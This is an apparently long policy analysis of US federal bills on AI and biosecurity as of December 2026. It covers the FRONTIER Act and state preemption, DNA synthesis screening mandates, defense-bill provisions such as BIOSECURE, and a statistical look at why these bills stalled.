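Three states, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), have already enacted frontier AI laws. Trahan's office describes these as closely related statutes that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. New York's law also covers biological weapons. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match California's. The state laws show that legislatures can impose such duties despite the usual objections to AI regulation. They are weaker evidence that Congress could, because Democrats controlled the government in all three states and the duties rely mostly on disclosure.

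Preemption had already met resistance in Congress, where the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. When the White House published its recommendations the next year, AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) said passage would be difficult and would require agreement with Senate Democrats. A safety group then criticized the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan for doing too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

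The FRONTIER Act is narrower than that draft. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate how people and businesses use AI. But those three areas cover much of the state frontier laws, including their duties on biological weapons.

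The sponsors' agreement weakened after Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat newly elected House caucus chair, was drafting a separate testing and auditing bill that would also allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*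 (2026).

Obernolte had drafted AI legislation over the summer and still hoped that House Republicans could pass it before 3 January, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill had no recorded vote at the start of December.

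Preemption was one likely obstacle to the FRONTIER Act by November, but Trahan's changes also added duties for developers, and it is not clear which change kept Obernolte from signing on. The sponsors also had little time, because they had introduced a complicated bill in the summer of an election year. The preemption dispute cannot explain the fate of S. 5616 or S. 2938, since neither would override state law.

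### Whether biology helps a broad AI bill

Supporters of broad AI bills can argue that biological weapons are a concrete reason to regulate that both parties accept. A member of Congress who distrusts rules on bias or online speech may still want to know whether a chatbot would help a terrorist grow a virus. Romney's bill followed this approach most consistently, limiting its evaluation to weapons and cyber risks. Some developers also accept the argument. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for testing requirements lists biological weapons as one of four risks.

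Mentioning biological weapons may help a bill attract sponsors from both parties. S. 5616, S. 3952 and the FRONTIER Act all mention them and all have bipartisan sponsors. But this is evidently not necessary, since Hawley and Blumenthal also sponsored a bill together without mentioning biology. Biology may help more with drafting, because testers can try to assess the risk before a model's release by comparing what people achieve with and without the model. Testers would have much more trouble predicting whether a single model will erode "healthy labor markets", one of the harms in S. 2938.

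The mandatory bills have not advanced, despite having sponsors from both parties. The only recorded committee approval in this group went to the 2024 version of the voluntary bill, which suggests that members care more about what a bill would require of companies than about which dangers it lists. The House also passed H.R. 3029, the voluntary DNA standards bill, which fits this pattern.

Critics of the broad approach reply that it ties a narrow security measure to a fight over regulation. The FRONTIER Act supports this criticism. It mentions biological weapons in a few words of a definition, and its duties apply to catastrophic risk as a whole, so the sponsors could not easily separate the biological part and pass it alone. A member who wants developers to test for biological risk has to wait for agreement on auditing, emergency powers and the rights of states.

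A narrow bill would not necessarily do better. S. 3741, which covers only nucleic acid synthesis and biosecurity oversight, avoided the preemption dispute and met no organized opposition, but it had no hearing on record by December 2026. Congress can also address AI and biology through the annual defense bills, though that route has obstacles too.

The preemption dispute may also leave more room for a federal duty on biological weapons than the FRONTIER Act's difficulties suggest. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a 1 December panel where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed broad preemption and said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted a single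 national approach, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

None of the three positions rules out a federal requirement to test AI models for biological weapons risks. Congress could limit a bill to a few security risks, as Romney proposed, and let stricter state laws stand, which would address Butler's concern but not Schruers's. Such a bill would still need votes from both parties, because Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, four short of the 60 generally needed to end debate.

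## AI and biology in the annual defense and intelligence acts

Congress has used the annual defense policy act to enact measures on AI and biotechnology. Most of these measures promote American biotechnology or protect it from China. No provision in the acts for fiscal years 2024 to 2026 is known to require an AI developer or a DNA provider to reduce biological risk. In July 2026, six senators proposed adding mandatory synthesis screening to the fiscal 2027 bill. Congress had not finished that bill by the start of December.

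### How the defense bill carries other measures

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) authorizes military programs and construction and sets the size of the armed forces. It authorized a record $901 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *Biosecure Act*, a page from ChemDiv, a company that supplies drug researchers. Most members of Congress represent bases, defense contractors or service members who depend on the act, and the leaders of the armed services committees do not want to be the first in decades to fail to pass it.

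The act also covers much besides defense. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* has eight divisions, including one each for the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard, and a final one called "Other Matters". Proposed amendments range even more widely. Those for the fiscal 2027 bill in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July include a legal definition of natural cheese and higher pensions for former employees of the auto-parts maker Delphi.

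A sponsor cannot bypass the usual committees completely. The armed services leaders by custom consult the committee responsible for a subject before accepting a measure outside their own jurisdiction, and an objection from that committee's leaders can keep the measure out of the defense bill. Much of this bargaining happens in private.

The intelligence committees write a similar annual bill for the spy agencies. Congress often passes it as part of the NDAA, as it did for fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

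### What Congress has enacted

The fiscal 2024 act, which became law in December 2023, has no known provision linking AI and biology. The clearest enacted link is in the fiscal 2025 act, which created a Pentagon pilot program on using AI in biotechnology for national security. According to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024), that act's biotechnology provisions came from proposals the commission made in May 2024. The commission's chairman, Senator Todd Young, argued that if the United States did not lead in biotechnology, its adversaries would. The pilot fits the goal of US leadership because it is meant to find uses for AI rather than assess how an attacker might misuse it.

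The fiscal 2026 act, Public Law 119-60, has much more on both subjects but mostly treats them separately. Its intelligence division has a title on AI and other emerging technologies, with separate subtitles for AI and biotechnology. The AI subtitle includes guidance on protecting AI from theft (section 6601) and a ban on using DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems (section 6604). The ban does not restrict what DeepSeek's app tells the public, which was Markey and Budd's concern.

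The biotechnology subtitle covers senior biotechnology officials, recruitment, the security of American biological data, and intelligence on foreign threats. Section 6615 concerns the agencies' purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA made in the United States, and its heading does not mention screening. Elsewhere in the division, section 6708 calls for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, on China's advances in biotechnology. The estimate could discuss AI, though AI is not its stated subject.

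The defense part of the act also requires the Pentagon to set up a Biotechnology Management Office, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act*. The office will oversee research, development and purchasing, but must rely on existing research funds. NSCEB listed the requirement as section 231 of the Senate committee's bill.

| Group | Enacted provisions |
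|---|---|
| Promotion of biotechnology | Fiscal 2025 pilot on AI for biotechnology; fiscal 2026 Biotechnology Management Office; section 6613 on biotechnology talent |
| Assessment of threats | Section 6612 on sharing intelligence about foreign biotechnological threats; section 6616 on Chinese investment; section 6708 on China's advances |
| Limits on federal purchasing | Section 6615 on domestic DNA and RNA; section 6703 on Chinese military companies in biotechnology; section 851, the BIOSECURE Act |
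| Duties on AI developers or DNA providers to reduce biological risk | None known |

Only the pilot clearly combines AI and biology. The purchasing limits affect private companies only if they want federal business, and they concern a supplier's ties to a foreign government. A domestic provider that ships a dangerous sequence without checking it would not break any of these rules.

### The end of a biosecurity center

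Section 6404 of the fiscal 2026 act reduces the government's dedicated biosecurity staff. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days, until about mid-June 2026, to close the National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center and abolish its director's post. The section is in a title on making the intelligence agencies more efficient.

The center's legal responsibilities pass to the Director of National Intelligence, who must appoint "an appropriate official" to oversee them. The new wording is weaker, because the law had described the center as a means to "prevent and halt" proliferation, and the director must now "support efforts to" do so. Congress also removed the language making the center the government's primary organization for integrating this work and the lead for the intelligence agencies.

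Section 6404 does not mention AI, but it matters to the AI-bio bills because several of them depend on an agency having people who can assess a new biological threat. A smaller team inside the director's office may do this work as well as a separate center and may avoid duplication, but it is also easier to reassign without anyone outside noticing. Congress required one report on what had happened to the center's staff and missions, due 90 days after enactment, and no later follow-up.

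### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act is the best example of a biotechnology security measure that first failed and then became law through the NDAA. It restricts federal money for equipment and services from biotechnology companies linked to foreign adversaries, especially China. Its sponsors were worried about Americans' genetic data and dependence on Chinese suppliers. The act does not specifically address the use of AI in biology.

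The 2024 bills, H.R. 8333 and S. 3558, did not become law. The following year, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, offered a revised version as an NDAA amendment, and the Senate passed its defense bill with the amendment on 9 October 2025. Mondaq's *BIOSECURE Included in Draft National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* reports that both chambers' bills contained a version, but McIntosh (2025), in *Senate Passes 2026 NDAA Including BIOSECURE Act Amendment*, writes that the House bill did not include the amendment. Negotiators kept the provision in the final bill, which became law in December 2025.

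The sponsors had substantially changed the bill between the two attempts. According to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act of 2026* (2025), the earlier text named four Chinese companies, while the amendment the Senate passed named none and set out two ways to put a company on the list of "biotechnology companies of concern". Companies on the Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies would be included automatically. Any other company would be added only if the White House budget office found that it was under a foreign adversary's control, worked in biotechnology and posed a risk to national security. Such a company would receive notice and have 90 days to respond.

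Agencies could not buy from a listed company, hire a contractor that used the listed company's products to perform the contract, or fund purchases from the listed company through grants and loans. The Senate text allowed a year to publish the list, another 180 days to write guidance, and up to a year after that to revise the federal purchasing rules. The bans would therefore begin two to three years after enactment. A company whose existing supplier was listed later would get five years to replace it.

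These changes addressed objections to the bill. Leaving out the names made it less like a punishment of particular companies, and the long transition gave drug makers time to find other suppliers. The restrictions also rest on the government's power to choose what it pays for, which the armed services committees regularly deal with.

S. 3741, the Senate bill for mandatory screening, is harder to fit into a defense act because it would regulate sales between private parties. S. 3741 and BIOSECURE could also both restrict the same supplier. A Chinese DNA company on the BIOSECURE list would lose federally funded orders but could still sell to private American buyers, and BIOSECURE would not require it to screen those orders.

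### A Pentagon rule for AI models

The Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill contains the most direct provision on AI and biology in any of these defense bills. Section 1654 would require the defense secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The Pentagon could not buy a model inconsistent with the framework.

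This would give AI developers a commercial reason to pass a biosecurity evaluation, as the White House's screening policy does for DNA providers. A developer might apply the same safeguards to its civilian products to avoid the cost of building two versions. But it could sell the Pentagon a restricted version and leave the public one unchanged. A company with no defense business could ignore the framework.

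The framework's effect would depend largely on what the secretary decides is an unacceptable risk. A strict framework could keep military scientists from using the models most helpful for developing vaccines or detecting an attack, while a loose one would change little. The Pentagon would probably need different rules for a general chatbot and for a tool used in a secure biodefense laboratory.

Section 882 of the same bill would bar certain companies and other organizations that work with the Pentagon from providing sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. Like the BIOSECURE Act, this section uses private parties' relationships with the government to control their dealings with foreign rivals.

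### The screening amendment

On 13 July 2026, Young filed amendment 6666 to the fiscal 2027 bill with Senators Alex Padilla, Tom Cotton, Amy Klobuchar, John Fetterman and Ted Budd, three Republicans and three Democrats in all. The amendment's first title, a revised version of S. 3741, covers synthesis screening and authorizes no money. The second would provide $30 million a year for five years for a network of up to six automated laboratories that researchers could control remotely.

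The screening title does not mention AI either, but the laboratory title mentions it as a tool for running and analyzing experiments. The laboratory title would have the National Science Foundation consider applicants' plans for security and "responsible access", but it does not specifically require the laboratories to screen experiments for biological hazards.

The text of the amendment in the Congressional Record fixes several problems in S. 3741:

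- It covers sales to foreign as well as American customers.
- It defines benchtop synthesizers and requires screening of the sequences and instructions that users enter into them. NIST would write security standards for the machines.
- It corrects the two mistaken cross-references in the bill's audit and enforcement provisions.
- It sets rules for test orders. Testers could have no financial interest in a competitor of the company they were testing, and those who followed NIST's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their false identities.

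The testing rules address the risk that testers could break a provider's terms of sale or even the law, since they have to lie convincingly to find out whether the provider checks its customers. The amendment also requires the Commerce Department to check whether a suspicious order that a provider reports is one of the tests. If so, the department would credit the provider and close the matter without involving the police.

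The amendment provides a place to send reports of suspicious orders but does not expressly require providers to send them or to keep records. The shared system for detecting split orders still covers only "potential sequences of concern". Under the amendment, the sequence screening rule does not prohibit a provider from making any sequence, so a provider that finds a match could still fill the order after confirming that the customer is legitimate. That is reasonable for a vaccine laboratory, but it means the rule relies on customer verification to stop dangerous buyers.

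The sponsors dropped the rule in S. 3741 that recipients of federal funds must buy from compliant providers. Every provider selling in the United States would have to screen anyway, so dropping the rule matters mainly for foreign suppliers beyond the reach of American courts.

The amendment already contained some of what the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked for in November, including coverage of foreign customers and benchtop machines. The group also wants NIST to test screening tools against AI-designed sequences, but the amendment did not expressly direct it to do so.

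### An antitrust exemption for AI companies

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed Amendment 6561 that day. It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks without violating antitrust law. The first risk it lists is that AI could "substantially facilitate" the development or use of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

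The amendment would go further and let competitors agree to delay or limit an AI model solely to reduce such risks. For example, two developers might find that their next models give useful help with a pathogen, but each might fear losing customers if the other releases first. An agreement to wait could be risky under antitrust law. The amendment would allow it if the companies first gave the attorney general written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

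Large developers could use safety as an excuse to slow competition. The amendment would put the burden of proving good faith on the companies and let the attorney general ask a court to stop an abuse. But the notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn why a model was delayed. The amendment would remove an obstacle to voluntary caution without requiring anyone to share a finding or delay a release. It may help most when the leading companies already agree about a risk.

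### The House amendments and two smaller Senate bills

NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 biotechnology amendments that House members filed. They include proposals for a national biotechnology office, manufacturing centers, teacher training, and a project to sequence the genomes of plants, animals and microbes on public lands. None concerns synthesis screening. The House screening bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced after the House passed its defense bill, so its sponsors would have had to base any amendment on other text.

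S. 4069 would direct NIST to set definitions, standards and frameworks that make biological datasets ready for use in AI models. Better data could speed up drug research but also improve design tools that someone might misuse. Young and Padilla had already filed an NDAA amendment on the subject in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Sen. Todd Young readies AI biotech bill package* (2025). In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still cited S. 4069 as an example of what Congress could consider.

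S. 4363, which would include engineering biology in the next biodefense threat assessment, overlaps with the 90-day review of biosecurity oversight in amendment 6666. An assessment of engineering biology would almost have to address AI design tools, though the research service's description of the bill does not mention them. Neither S. 4069 nor S. 4363 is part of amendment 6666 or on the commission's House list.

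### The fiscal 2027 bill in December 2026

The Senate ordered both July amendments "to lie on the table", which here means that a senator could call them up later. The next day, senators voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate on the defense bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to President Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The dispute was unrelated to DNA screening, but it kept the screening amendment from coming up that week.

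The House passed its own bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, mostly along party lines. It includes a program for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department. The program could record a biosecurity problem with a military AI system, although MeriTalk does not describe it as a biological measure.

Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, and disagreement over total defense spending was the largest obstacle. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the policy act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time".

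At the start of December, no final text was public and no vote on either July amendment had been recorded. Section 1654 is in a stronger position because it is already in the Senate committee's bill. Negotiators could still add the screening title if the commerce committees' leaders agreed, but they would have to settle the rules for an industry during a dispute about Iran and the defense budget. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, Democratic majorities in both chambers will have to start over with a new bill.

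## Why some bills advanced and others stalled

Each row below groups a bill with its companion and any later version, because these share most of their text. The last row covers one section of a larger bill. The stages are as of early December 2026.

| Bill | Sponsors' parties | What it does about AI | Legal force | Committee | Furthest stage | Reintroduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2399, H.R. 4704 (2023), Risk Assessment Act | D, R | Has ASPR assess whether AI can help make weapons | Study | Senate health; House Energy and Commerce | Referral | None on record |
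| S. 2346 (2023), S. 501 (2025), strategy bill | R, D | Requires a strategy for AI misuse | Study and plan | Senate health | Referral | Yes |
| S. 2333 (2023), PAHPA renewal | D, I, R | Orders a study of AI threats | Study; voluntary DNA guidance | Senate health | Senate calendar | New renewal in 2026, announced without AI |
| H.R. 4702, S. 2400 (2023), Securing Gene Synthesis Act | D | Nothing | Mandate | House Energy and Commerce; Senate health | Referral | None on record |
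| S. 2356 (2023), Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act | D, R | Nothing | Voluntary standard | Senate health | Referral | None on record |
| H.R. 9194 (2024), H.R. 3029 (2025), Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | D, R | Adds AI to the risks NIST studies | Voluntary standard | House science; Senate commerce | Passed House | Yes |
| S. 5616 (2024), Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | R, D, I | Tests models before release | Mandate | Senate commerce | Referral | None on record |
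| S. 4178 (2024), S. 3952 (2026), Future of AI Innovation Act | R, D | Offers developers tests | Voluntary standard | Senate commerce | Committee approval (2024) | Yes |
| S. 2938 (2025), AI Risk Evaluation Act | R, D | Tests models, without naming biology | Mandate | Senate commerce | Referral | Still pending |
| S. 3741 (2026), Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | R, D | Nothing in the text | Mandate | Senate commerce | Referral | Still pending; revised as a defense amendment |
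| H.R. 10197 (2026), DNA screening bill | R, D | Nothing in the title | Mandate | House Energy and Commerce | Referral | Still pending |
| H.R. 9925 (2026), FRONTIER Act | R, D | Requires risk plans and audits | Mandate | House Energy and Commerce | Referral | Still pending |
| Section 1654, Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Committee bill | Sets biosecurity rules for models the Pentagon buys | Purchasing rule | Senate Armed Services | Committee approval | Still pending |

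Excluding the defense section, the table lists 17 bills in 12 groups. Four bills got out of committee: S. 2333, H.R. 9194, H.R. 3029 and S. 4178. Only H.R. 3029 has passed a chamber, and none has become law. The gene synthesis bills of 2023 are useful for comparison because they do not mention AI.

### How much the failures prove

Most bills fail, whatever their subject. The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws, or about 1.7% of its bills, which were numbered past 10,500 in the House and 5,600 in the Senate. The 119th Congress's 60th law was the defense act of December 2025. By the end of January 2026, senators alone had introduced more than 3,700 bills, so the share enacted was below 2% even before counting House bills. That share could rise, because the 119th has a month left and Congress often passes many laws in its last weeks. Hopkins and her coauthor, Ishan Mehta, write that Congress has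 been enacting fewer bills than ever.

These rates don't count text that becomes law inside another bill. The BIOSECURE bills of 2024, for example, count as failures, although a revised version passed as part of the defense act a year later. The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that Congress had enacted no bills giving an agency broad power to regulate AI, so the rate for those bills is zero.

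If each bill had, say, a 2% chance of becoming law, the chance that ten independent bills would all fail would be about 82% (0.98^10). Ten failures are therefore very weak evidence about whether pairing AI with biology hurts a bill. The chance of an unbroken run of failures would fall below 5% only after about 150 bills.

The bills' outcomes are not independent. Companion bills usually fail together, and a reintroduced bill often meets the same objections as its predecessor. If all 17 bills were independent, the chance that none would become law would be about 71%. Counting each of the 12 groups of related bills once raises it to 78%, and even those groups overlap, since S. 2333 absorbed ideas from several other bills. The failure of all 17 is therefore less surprising than a simple count of the bills suggests.

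The 2% figure may be too low for bills with sponsors from both parties. But even if each bill had a 10% chance, ten independent bills would all fail about 35% of the time. Committee approval is a more useful outcome to compare because some of these bills received it.

### Weaker duties

None of the seven mandatory bills got out of committee, while four of the ten that order studies or set voluntary standards did. If each text is counted once, three of the six non-mandatory texts advanced and none of the six mandatory ones did. If legal force made no difference, the chance that all three successes would be non-mandatory is about 1 in 11. This suggests that legal force matters but is far from proving it.

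The weakest bills are the main exceptions. The Risk Assessment Act, the strategy bill and the voluntary guidance bill (S. 2356) would have required nothing of companies, yet none got its own markup. Light requirements seem to make committee approval possible but not likely.

Some of the mandatory bills were also introduced late. S. 5616 was introduced 15 days before its Congress ended, and H.R. 10197 and the FRONTIER Act in the last six months of theirs. Still, a committee approved H.R. 9194 within six weeks of its introduction, so a late start matters less for a bill that leaders consider harmless.

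Congress sometimes passes binding rules in this area. BIOSECURE limits what agencies and their contractors can buy, and section 1654 would limit the Pentagon's purchases of AI models. Both concern federal money, which Congress may find easier to restrict than private sales. A DNA screening mandate for the whole market would cover private sales, so it may be harder to pass.

### The choice of committee

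Gene synthesis bills have fared differently in different committees. The health committees never voted on the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, but the House science committee approved both versions of the NIST bill, the second a day after its introduction. H.R. 3029 also had support in the committee's leadership, as its Republican cosponsor, Rich McCormick, chairs the investigations and oversight subcommittee, according to the National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). In September he and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, asked three science agencies what new legal authority they needed to protect biosecurity.

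A sponsor's seat on the relevant committee is not always enough to advance a bill. Markey and Budd both sat on the Senate health committee, but it took up AI only as part of S. 2333.

It is also hard to tell whether a bill's progress depended on which committee received it or on whether it imposed a requirement, because the science committee has not had to decide on a screening mandate. The Senate commerce committee has handled both voluntary and mandatory bills. It approved voluntary AI tests in 2024 and has not acted on the mandatory bills, which suggests that the requirement matters more there. But it has not acted on H.R. 3029 or the newer voluntary testing bill either.

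Committee approval also does not guarantee enactment. An undated scorecard on the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's summary of H.R. 3029 lists 13 bills through committee in the 119th Congress, seven through the House and one signed into law. Those numbers may have risen since.

### Must-pass bills

The enacted measures most similar to the AI and biosecurity bills, the fiscal 2025 pilot program on AI in biotechnology and the BIOSECURE Act, both passed as part of annual defense authorization acts. BIOSECURE had failed as a separate bill, so attaching it to must-pass legislation probably helped. Its sponsors had also softened it, which may partly explain why it passed.

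The PAHPA renewal was also considered a must-pass bill, but Congress was able to use short extensions instead. A sponsor who wants to attach a proposal to a larger bill therefore has reason to consider what would happen if that bill failed. The defense act has passed much more reliably, though Congress has not finished this year's version.

H.R. 3029 passed the House on its own, so a modest measure can get that far without being attached to a larger bill. It is still unknown whether such a measure could pass both chambers that way.

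### Executive action

Committee approvals did not clearly slow while executive policies were in force, so the dates do not suggest that executive action displaced legislation. The Senate health committee approved S. 2333 three months before President Biden's AI order. Two other committees approved H.R. 9194 and S. 4178 in the summer of 2024, when both the order and the screening framework were in force. The House science committee approved H.R. 3029 in April 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's order and six days before he issued his own order on biological research.

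The idea that executive action displaced legislation fits S. 2356 and the Risk Assessment Act better, since such action soon covered much of what each bill proposed. It also fits the two mandatory screening bills, which were introduced while the new White House policy was overdue.

Sponsors have also drawn on executive orders for their bills. Mehta and Hopkins describe S. 3741 as an attempt to align the law with Trump's order. In a brief supporting the bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also traces the bill's mandate to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act. A sponsor can therefore present the bill as continuing the work of both parties.

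Meanwhile, in July 2026, the White House issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers plans to make a dangerous pathogen that researchers have designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building design software, unless an entity of concern is involved. Like the November screening policy, it therefore does not cover most AI models. The research service suggests that Congress could write the two policies into law, draft something different, or continue to defer to the executive branch and oversee its actions.

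### Industry support

DNA companies and the heads of leading AI companies support mandatory screening, but the bill that passed the House does not require it. S. 3741 has the best-known industry supporters of any bill in the table but has not had a hearing. A bill can pass by unanimous consent only if no member objects. Industry support makes an objection less likely, but it does not give a committee chair a reason to act soon.

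Industry support may also be less firm than it looks. Mehta and Hopkins say it is relatively rare for companies to want requirements for their own industry, but they caution that the details matter, citing confidential conversations with leaders of two industry groups. A company can endorse a mandate in principle but object once a draft sets the minimum sequence length or the cost of an audit. No company has done so publicly, perhaps because neither bill has reached the stage where such details are settled.

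BIOSECURE, whose sponsors gave affected businesses a longer transition, suggests that it can be more useful to soften opposition than to collect endorsements.

### The AI label

Nine of the 17 bills deal mainly with AI, and one of them, S. 4178, got out of committee, compared with three of the other eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about a quarter of the time, so the table gives only slight support to the idea that labeling a bill as AI legislation hurts its chances. Most of the mandatory AI bills would also regulate powerful companies, which is a better explanation for their failure than the AI label.

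The NIST bill is the best comparison because its text barely changed between the 2024 AI package and the 2026 House vote. After that vote, in *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee presented the bill, together with a geothermal energy bill, as support for innovation and national security. The NIST bill advanced both as an AI bill and as a biotechnology bill.

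Supporters have also described S. 3741 in different ways. Its sponsors' announcement does not mention AI, while Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describes the bill as a response to "AI-era biosecurity risks". This probably helps the bill, because members who dislike AI regulation can support DNA screening for other reasons, which they cannot do with a bill to test AI models.

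### Momentum and the problem of counting activity

Mehta and Hopkins offer a broader explanation of why DNA screening has received so much attention. They use a framework from the political scientist John Kingdon, in which policy can change when officials recognize a problem, a workable solution exists, and political conditions are favorable.

Several events drew attention to the risk of selling synthetic DNA without proper screening. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. Scientists also rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus from synthetic DNA, and the COVID-19 pandemic and advances in AI later added to the concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites recent tests in which several American companies were willing to ship fragments of listed viruses to home addresses without asking questions. Screening began with the industry's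 voluntary protocols and later became part of federal guidance and purchasing rules. Both parties saw a national security issue, which helped politically. In 2021 US intelligence agencies said publicly for the first time that North Korea had produced biological weapons agents.

Mehta and Hopkins cite a rise in federal actions on screening as evidence of momentum. They count three between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, about an eighteenfold increase in the yearly rate. But none of the 18 is a federal statute. Five are entries for bills, three are executive orders, two are letters, one is a screening framework, and the other seven are strategies, reports and agency announcements. The only statute in their table is a 2022 California law on gene synthesis at the state's public universities.

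The count also rises when a measure is reintroduced or replaced. H.R. 9194 and H.R. 3029 are counted separately, although they are the same bill in two Congresses. Biden's order and framework count as two actions, and Trump's order to replace the framework counts as a third. A count of legal duties would be very different, because no general federal law required providers to screen private customers' orders in 2006, and none does now.

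The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) reported in its June 2026 newsletter that 35 of its recommendations had received bipartisan legislative action and that members of Congress had introduced 27 bills containing them. These figures show that the commission is good at finding sponsors, but they are little help in predicting how many recommendations will become law.

Activity is still worth measuring as a sign of attention, which is what Kingdon's framework explains best. Mehta and Hopkins treat the growth in activity as evidence that a policy window has opened. Testing that claim would require a different measure, such as committee votes or enacted duties. They acknowledge obstacles, including disputes over jurisdiction and staff cuts at the health department, but think agreement between the parties may overcome gridlock. The House vote on H.R. 3029 slightly supports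 their view, though S. 3741 has not had a hearing.

Epstein and colleagues describe the same history as a "progression of reactive steps" by government and private groups. That description fits the executive branch's record better, because officials have repeatedly revised screening rules after a new technology or a new president made the old ones unsatisfactory.

### Four meanings of durability

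A bill can be durable in four ways, and success in one does not imply success in another.

Reintroduction is the easiest kind of progress because it takes only one willing member of Congress. Of the eight texts from the 118th Congress, sponsors reintroduced three in the 119th: the strategy bill, the NIST bill and the voluntary AI testing bill. None of the three would impose a mandate on companies. The draft of H.R. 3029 still had its predecessor's bill number at the top. Reintroduction doesn't always lead to further progress, and S. 501 has been in committee since February 2025.

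It is harder to judge how well measures survive a change of president because the period contains only one, in January 2025. A new Congress with a new Senate majority had begun 17 days earlier, so the effects of the three changes are difficult to separate. The three reintroduced bills survived all three. Biden's AI order did not, but the idea of requiring grantees to buy from companies that screen returned in a stronger form under Trump.

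When a bill's sponsor leaves Congress, the bill continues only if another member is willing to lead it, and having cosponsors does not guarantee that. Andrea Salinas took over the NIST bill from Yadira Caraveo, and McCormick stayed on. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act was not reintroduced after Anna Eshoo left the House, even though Markey was still in the Senate. S. 5616 had four sponsors besides Mitt Romney, but none is on record as having revived it after he retired.

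No bill in the table has been enacted. Enactment is the hardest step and the only one that creates a legal duty. A law could still lose its funding or be repealed, but it would not expire at the end of a two-year Congress, as a pending bill does.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Republicans will lose their committee chairmanships, including Babin's of the science committee and McCormick's of its oversight panel. Any late replies to Babin and McCormick's September letters will go to the new chairs. The change need not hurt the NIST bill, because its lead sponsor is a Democrat and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat in 2024, praised the first version.

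The change could matter more for mandatory bills. Republicans controlled the House throughout the period in the table, and their leaders decided which bills reached the floor. This may partly explain the poor record of mandates. If Democratic committees approve a screening mandate in 2027, that will strengthen the case that the pattern resulted from party control of the House rather than a general advantage for bills that impose weak duties.

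Maria Cantwell chaired the Senate commerce committee when it approved S. 4178, and she will be in line to lead it again if she remains its senior Democrat. She has sponsored legislation on AI testing, but only voluntary testing.

Todd Young, Alex Padilla, John Fetterman and Ted Budd, who sponsored the screening amendment to the defense bill, were not up for re-election this year. They won their seats in 2022, for terms that run until January 2029. The proposal therefore depends less on its original authors, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, than it did in January. Budd could also sponsor the strategy bill in the next Congress.

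With 56 Senate seats, Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end most debates. If every Democrat and the screening amendment's three Republican sponsors voted to end debate, they would be one vote short.

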